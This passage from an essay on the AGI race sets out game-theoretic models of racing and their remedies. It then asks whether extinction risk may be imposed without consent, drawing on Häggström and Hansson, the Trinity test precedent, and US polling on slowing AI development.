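Countries can build trust by dealing with each other repeatedly. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat is strongest while AGI seems far away, because many rounds remain in which to punish cheating. When AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, there may be no later round in which to carry out the threat.

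Tan sees a similar danger near the end of a race. Monitoring can calm both sides while neither is close to AGI, but a country that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Both results suggest that an agreement is easier to reach early.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Racers also differ in how safe they think they are. Tan shows what happens when a player trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. Its reason to deploy first grows by

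D × (own chance of success − rival's chance of success)

In the earlier example, D is 20 and deploying lowers a player's payoff by 1. If a player gives itself an 85 per cent chance of building safe AGI and its rival 75 per cent, the 10-point difference, multiplied by D, adds 2 to the value of deploying first. That outweighs the loss of 1, so the player would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. The added value grows with D, so the players that fear a catastrophe most may be the keenest to race. This resembles the reasoning of careful companies that joined the race to keep AGI out of worse hands, though if two companies each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong.

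Tan links this to the "unilateralist's curse", a term from a 2016 paper by Bostrom and two colleagues. The curse arises when any one of several actors can go ahead without the others' consent, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose launching a system would be a mistake, and each of ten companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe and launching it. The chance that at least one company launches it is 65 per cent.

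Companies use similar methods and tests, so their mistakes are correlated, which makes it less likely that at least one will go wrong than if their mistakes were independent. But the unilateralist's curse can arise even when no company is reckless or greedy. It gives companies a reason to give weight to their competitors' doubts, and governments a reason not to leave the decision to each company alone.

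### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region, one of which is liability. Before deploying AGI, a developer would hand over a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to come before any harm because nobody could collect it after an extinction. Only the leader would pay it, so it would not cancel out as the shared harm does.

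To delay deployment until it benefits the two players taken together, the penalty has to be twice the harm a catastrophe would do to each. In the example, that penalty is 40, which would raise the value at which players deploy from 1.2 to 8.2. Tan admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat, and could be large enough for disasters that people would survive. The proposal also needs an authority that can take the money. A government can take it from a company, but no one can reliably take it from the United States or China.

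The other remedy is to share the prize. If the rival were sure to receive half of the winner's gains, nobody would have a reason to deploy first, and in the example 43 per cent would be enough. One way to do this is a "windfall clause", under which the winner agrees in advance to share its profits from AGI. This could reassure companies that compete mainly for money, but it is less convincing between rival powers, because a country that could dominate the world could also break its promise to share.

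### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, while the real race has several companies in each of two countries. The two governments might agree to hold back and then fail to control their own companies. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. They also treat the harm as known, but a government that fears losing control may face one that does not.

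A race can also be rational for the leader who orders it but irrational for the country, because leaders' interests may differ from those of the countries or companies they lead. A president facing an election may reject an agreement whose benefits would take decades to arrive. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could allow an individual to live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The author replied that government leaders do not consider this, although the heads of AI companies might. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would also gain power over their compatriots as well as foreign rivals.

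Some of the missing features could make cooperation easier. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that conditions for cooperation could emerge when risks such as misuse and misalignment build up during a race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is small but growing as people see more danger. They cite a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are evidence of concern, but a government that worries about losing control of AI can still worry more about China.

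The most serious gap is that nobody has measured the payoffs, so the models can show which beliefs would make racing rational but not whether those beliefs are true.

### Rational for each side, but not justified

Even if racing is rational for each side, it may not be justified. A Nash equilibrium can explain why a race continues without giving any reason to think the race is good.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how a state's interests can differ from humanity's. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control and endangering human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control will build, because building carries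 the lower risk.

Suppose instead that extinction is ten times as bad as Chinese domination, and that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If domination counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 1 from building and 0.38 from holding back. The physicist Arthur Compton held a more extreme version of this view. When he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

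Tan's comparison with what is best for society also leaves out everyone outside the race. His imaginary planner adds up only the harm to the two racers, so the ideal penalty is twice the harm to each. But a global catastrophe would hurt everyone else too, and counting that harm would raise the ideal penalty and delay deployment further.

If the race is a coordination game, the claim that there is no choice becomes even weaker. A country in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it trusted its rival completely, but in a coordination game it races only because it lacks that trust. Whether the race is justified therefore depends partly on what the country has done to build trust. A government that refused a workable agreement could hardly claim that its rival had forced it to race.

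## Whether the risk may be imposed on people who have not agreed to it

Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe are not players in any of these games. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares their position with that of a family in a taxi. A drawbridge is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Sam Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because AGI might bring people far more than five minutes, but a larger benefit is usually a reason to ask them.

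### The consent argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The race to AGI exposes almost everyone alive to a risk of death.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to it.
3. Exposing people to a grave risk without their agreement needs a special justification.
4. Expected benefits that outweigh the expected harms are not enough to provide one.

If all four are true, the race is unjustified unless something besides its expected benefits justifies it.

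A company that joined the race to make it safer can challenge the first premise by arguing that if its entry lowers the risk for everybody, nobody has grounds to complain, just as nobody needs to consent to a fire brigade. But no company has the figures to show that its entry lowers the risk for everybody.

Some people reject the second premise, arguing that the more than a billion people who use AI have in a sense agreed to the risk. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to superintelligence, and a catastrophe would also kill people who have never used AI.

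The fourth premise is the most disputed. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) supports it with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Releasing the gas leads to more expected deaths (10 rather than 0.9), but Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

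The example fits the race badly, since an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone alike. Two of Hansson's other points fit better. The first is that adding up expected benefits lets a gain for one person offset a danger to another. The second is that expected values are a good guide mainly when luck evens out over many events. If experts expect a seat-belt law to prevent 100 deaths a year, it will prevent roughly that many because there are so many accidents, but luck cannot even out over a single event that ends humanity.

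Expected values still matter. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and he thinks that figure deserves serious weight. But someone who fully counts the benefits of AGI can still want a further reason for exposing people to a danger they never agreed to.

### Why driving is different

People risk one another's lives all the time. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that anyone who opposes AGI on principle because it might kill people would be a hypocrite, since their own drive to work might kill someone too. Santa Clara University's *Should AI require societal informed consent?* notes that drivers never get the consent of the bystanders they endanger.

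A strict requirement of consent would let anyone veto everyone else's driving and almost every new technology. Häggström accepts this point and concludes that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit projects that affect whole societies. He asks for democratic consent instead.

Hansson looks for a rule that permits driving without permitting every risk. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, which other considerations can sometimes override. A rule that allowed a risk only if each person exposed to it gained more than she risked would ban driving, because most people gain nothing from a particular stranger's car. But if everyone may drive, each person accepts a danger from others and gets the freedom to drive in return. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never uses, while using goods from a factory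 that pollutes another town.

Such an exchange can still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society where one class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society. He therefore proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

The race currently fails this test because a few companies endanger everyone, and almost nobody can impose a comparable risk in return. Supporters could argue that AGI is part of a wider exchange, in which people everywhere benefit from medicines and machines that others invented. That argument is fair for ordinary technology, but the danger from AGI may be larger than everything else in the exchange, and no company or country has bound itself to share the gains.

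The size of the risk also matters. According to Hansson, people who propose a level below which a risk of death is of little concern usually choose one in 100,000 or one in a million, and hardly ever more than one in 10,000. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment is 500 times one in 10,000, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent for extinction is 40 times that level.

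Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a much higher risk, up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

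*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that philosophers often treat compensation as a necessary part of justifying everyday risks. After a car accident, an insurer can pay the victim or the family, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

People also cannot avoid the danger by moving away. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes the legal philosopher John Oberdiek's view that a risk can harm people even if nothing goes wrong, because it leaves them with too few safe options. A reviewer for Jotwell finds this unconvincing when the victim never learns of the risk and it never causes an injury. But whether or not a risk is itself a harm, one that nobody can escape needs a better justification than one people can avoid.

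### Who would gain from the gamble

The race might also be justified if it benefits each person it endangers. In Bostrom's models, the average person can gain life expectancy from AGI even at a high risk of catastrophe. But his comparison with surgery leaves out the need for consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen her life.

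The gravely ill can answer that they never agreed to wait. Their objection is serious because no choice about AGI has everyone's consent, and a government that delays it also decides for people who will die in the meantime. A patient who wants to take the risk may not care much about the difference between imposing a danger and withholding a cure. But AGI, unlike an experimental drug that patients can choose for themselves, can't be launched only for the people who want it.

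Contractualism, the view that an action is right only if it can be justified to every individual, offers one way to compare these claims. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that, under this view, many small benefits cannot add up to outweigh one person's large loss. In the version he criticises, the strongest individual claim wins, and a claim's strength depends on how much the person can expect to gain or lose before anyone knows the outcome.

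Suppose, for illustration, that launching AGI today would carry a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that launching it in ten years would carry a 7 per cent risk. Suppose also that AGI could immediately cure a patient who will otherwise die this year. She has an 80 per cent chance of survival if AGI is launched today and none if it is launched in ten years. A healthy 20-year-old has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a launch today and about a 92 per cent chance of surviving both the ten-year wait and the later launch. Launching today therefore raises the patient's chance of survival by 80 percentage points and lowers the 20-year-old's by 12. This version could imply that the patient's claim takes priority, even if there are a thousand 20-year-olds for every patient.

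Rüger rejects this version because he thinks it has implications few contractualists would accept. He prefers to judge by the harms people end up suffering. By that standard, a young person killed by a hasty launch could have as strong a complaint as a patient who died waiting.

The example also depends on AGI producing a cure instantly. If AGI had only a one-in-ten chance of producing a treatment in time, the patient would gain 8 percentage points from haste, less than the 20-year-old would lose. New drugs take years to test, so the gravely ill may have a much weaker claim to haste than the example suggests.

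Poor people may have a strong claim too. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. But if poor people got the new medicines last, or gained far less than a few investors, the race would still fail Hansson's test of fairness.

Some philosophers try to settle such conflicts by imagining what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions. John Harsanyi supposed that each person would have an equal chance of being anyone, and would therefore choose whatever was best on average. John Rawls thought that people would make the worst position as good as possible. People following Harsanyi's rule could accept the race if its odds were good enough, whereas people following Rawls's would give good odds no weight. Because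 the result depends on which rule is used, this imagined agreement is a poor substitute for asking people.

### The Trinity test

The closest precedent is the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely. The project's leaders assigned three physicists to examine the question, and went ahead without asking anyone outside the project.

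Häggström quotes the last sentence of the three physicists' report, which calls "further work on the subject highly desirable". He compares this to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI found that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". OpenAI released the model anyway. The physicists' report is dated 1946, after the test, so it shows that some doubt remained afterwards, but not what the people in charge had read beforehand.

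Accounts of how large the danger seemed differ by a factor of at least 300,000. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said that by one account the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance as high as 10 per cent. Arthur Compton put it below one in three million, according to Kicevski (2025). If Fermi's estimate was sincere, a few scientists took an outrageous gamble with everyone's lives, whereas many people would have accepted the risk if Compton's was sound.

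The first atomic bomb test did not ignite the atmosphere, and scientists now know that it could not have, but that does not settle whether the decision to go ahead was right. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* distinguishes objective risk from risk that exists only because people lack knowledge, and argues that only objective risk should weaken a person's complaint. The objective risk of ignition was probably zero. But someone who fires a gun at a stranger without knowing whether it is loaded does wrong even if the gun is empty.

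The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before they release superintelligence. He calculated a 90 per cent chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The comparison with Trinity is weakest here because the physicists could use established laws to work out how heat spreads through air, but no such laws describe what a superintelligence would do. Any estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

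Even good physicists can miscalculate. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The designers expected the hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

Two other differences make the race harder to defend than the Trinity test. Trinity was a single event, whereas AI companies keep releasing stronger models, each of which may bring new dangers. The Manhattan Project was also a wartime secret, so its leaders could not have consulted the public. AI companies discuss the risk of extinction openly, and governments have had years to ask people what they think.

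### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Larger majorities favour caution, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and the Axios Harris poll described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

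| Poll | Date and sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | 2025, US public | Get AI right slowly, or advance fast despite mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% fast |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Careful, to manage risks, or rapid, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | Too quickly, right pace, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
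| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026, Americans | Whether AI is moving too fast or too slowly | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, US adults | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

The wording of the question clearly affects the size of the majority. Few people will choose making mistakes over getting something right, so the Axios Harris result is weak evidence of how much delay people would accept. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 per cent did, but the share who thought AI was moving too fast was still about the same as in the AP-NORC poll. That finding therefore seems fairly reliable.

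People are less consistent about what to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that most wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. A government may have to choose between these goals, even though a person can want all of them.

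People view superintelligence less favourably than AI in general. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this policy and makes a similar demand in its Statement on Superintelligence, but Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the result. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that this poll included five versions of the argument for beating China, and a majority rejected each one.

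If people applied Bostrom's reasoning to their own life expectancy, older people would favour faster development more than younger people. Poll results on this are mixed. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over. But in a YouGov poll from late May, 28 per cent of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18 per cent of older people. Both polls were about AI generally, and many respondents were probably thinking of jobs or chatbots rather than longer lives.

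Americans make up only about 4 per cent of humanity. Häggström cites a 2025 report that the British public wanted stricter AI rules than its government did, and he thinks a silent majority, at least in the West, supports slowing down. The evidence is far too limited to say what most people in Africa, Asia or Latin America want.

### Whether governments can agree on people's behalf

A poll lacks the authority of a vote, and most people answer without studying the subject. Democracies usually handle shared risks through elected governments, which license drivers and regulate power stations without asking each citizen. If a government has properly approved the race, its citizens may have consented in the only way that is practical in a large society.

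Supporters of the race in the United States can point out that the president won an election and openly opposes slowing down. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but an elected government still has the right to make unpopular policy.

What the government has approved is less clear. It has announced that it wants to win the race and has signed a voluntary accord with the companies. But the companies are free to build superintelligence mainly because no law stops them, and the absence of a law is a weak form of approval, especially when the danger is this large.

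Häggström thinks democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition had been met. The midterms of November 2026 came somewhat closer to meeting them, since data centres were a prominent issue in major races. But voters who oppose data centres may be concerned about their electricity bills rather than AI risk, and 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI better.

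Voters also disagree about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Companies have even less authority than the government to accept a risk of death for other people, though this lack of faith may lead some to prefer that companies decide.

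Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so its support for AI is poor evidence that they consent to the risk. Consent is even harder to claim for the almost four in five people who live in neither China nor the United States. An American president can claim to act for Americans, but not for Brazilians or Kenyans, who would die in the same catastrophe. Their governments could protest or negotiate, but they cannot make either country stop.

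*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI because of this kind of danger. Such a duty would give people abroad some protection without requiring each person's consent, but it is hard to enforce against a superpower.

An international body could come closer to real authorisation if the countries at risk had votes in it, information about the dangers and a guaranteed share of the benefits. It could not require unanimity, because then any one country could block a cure that the others wanted. An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave most of humanity without a say, whether the two countries agreed to race, slow down or stop.
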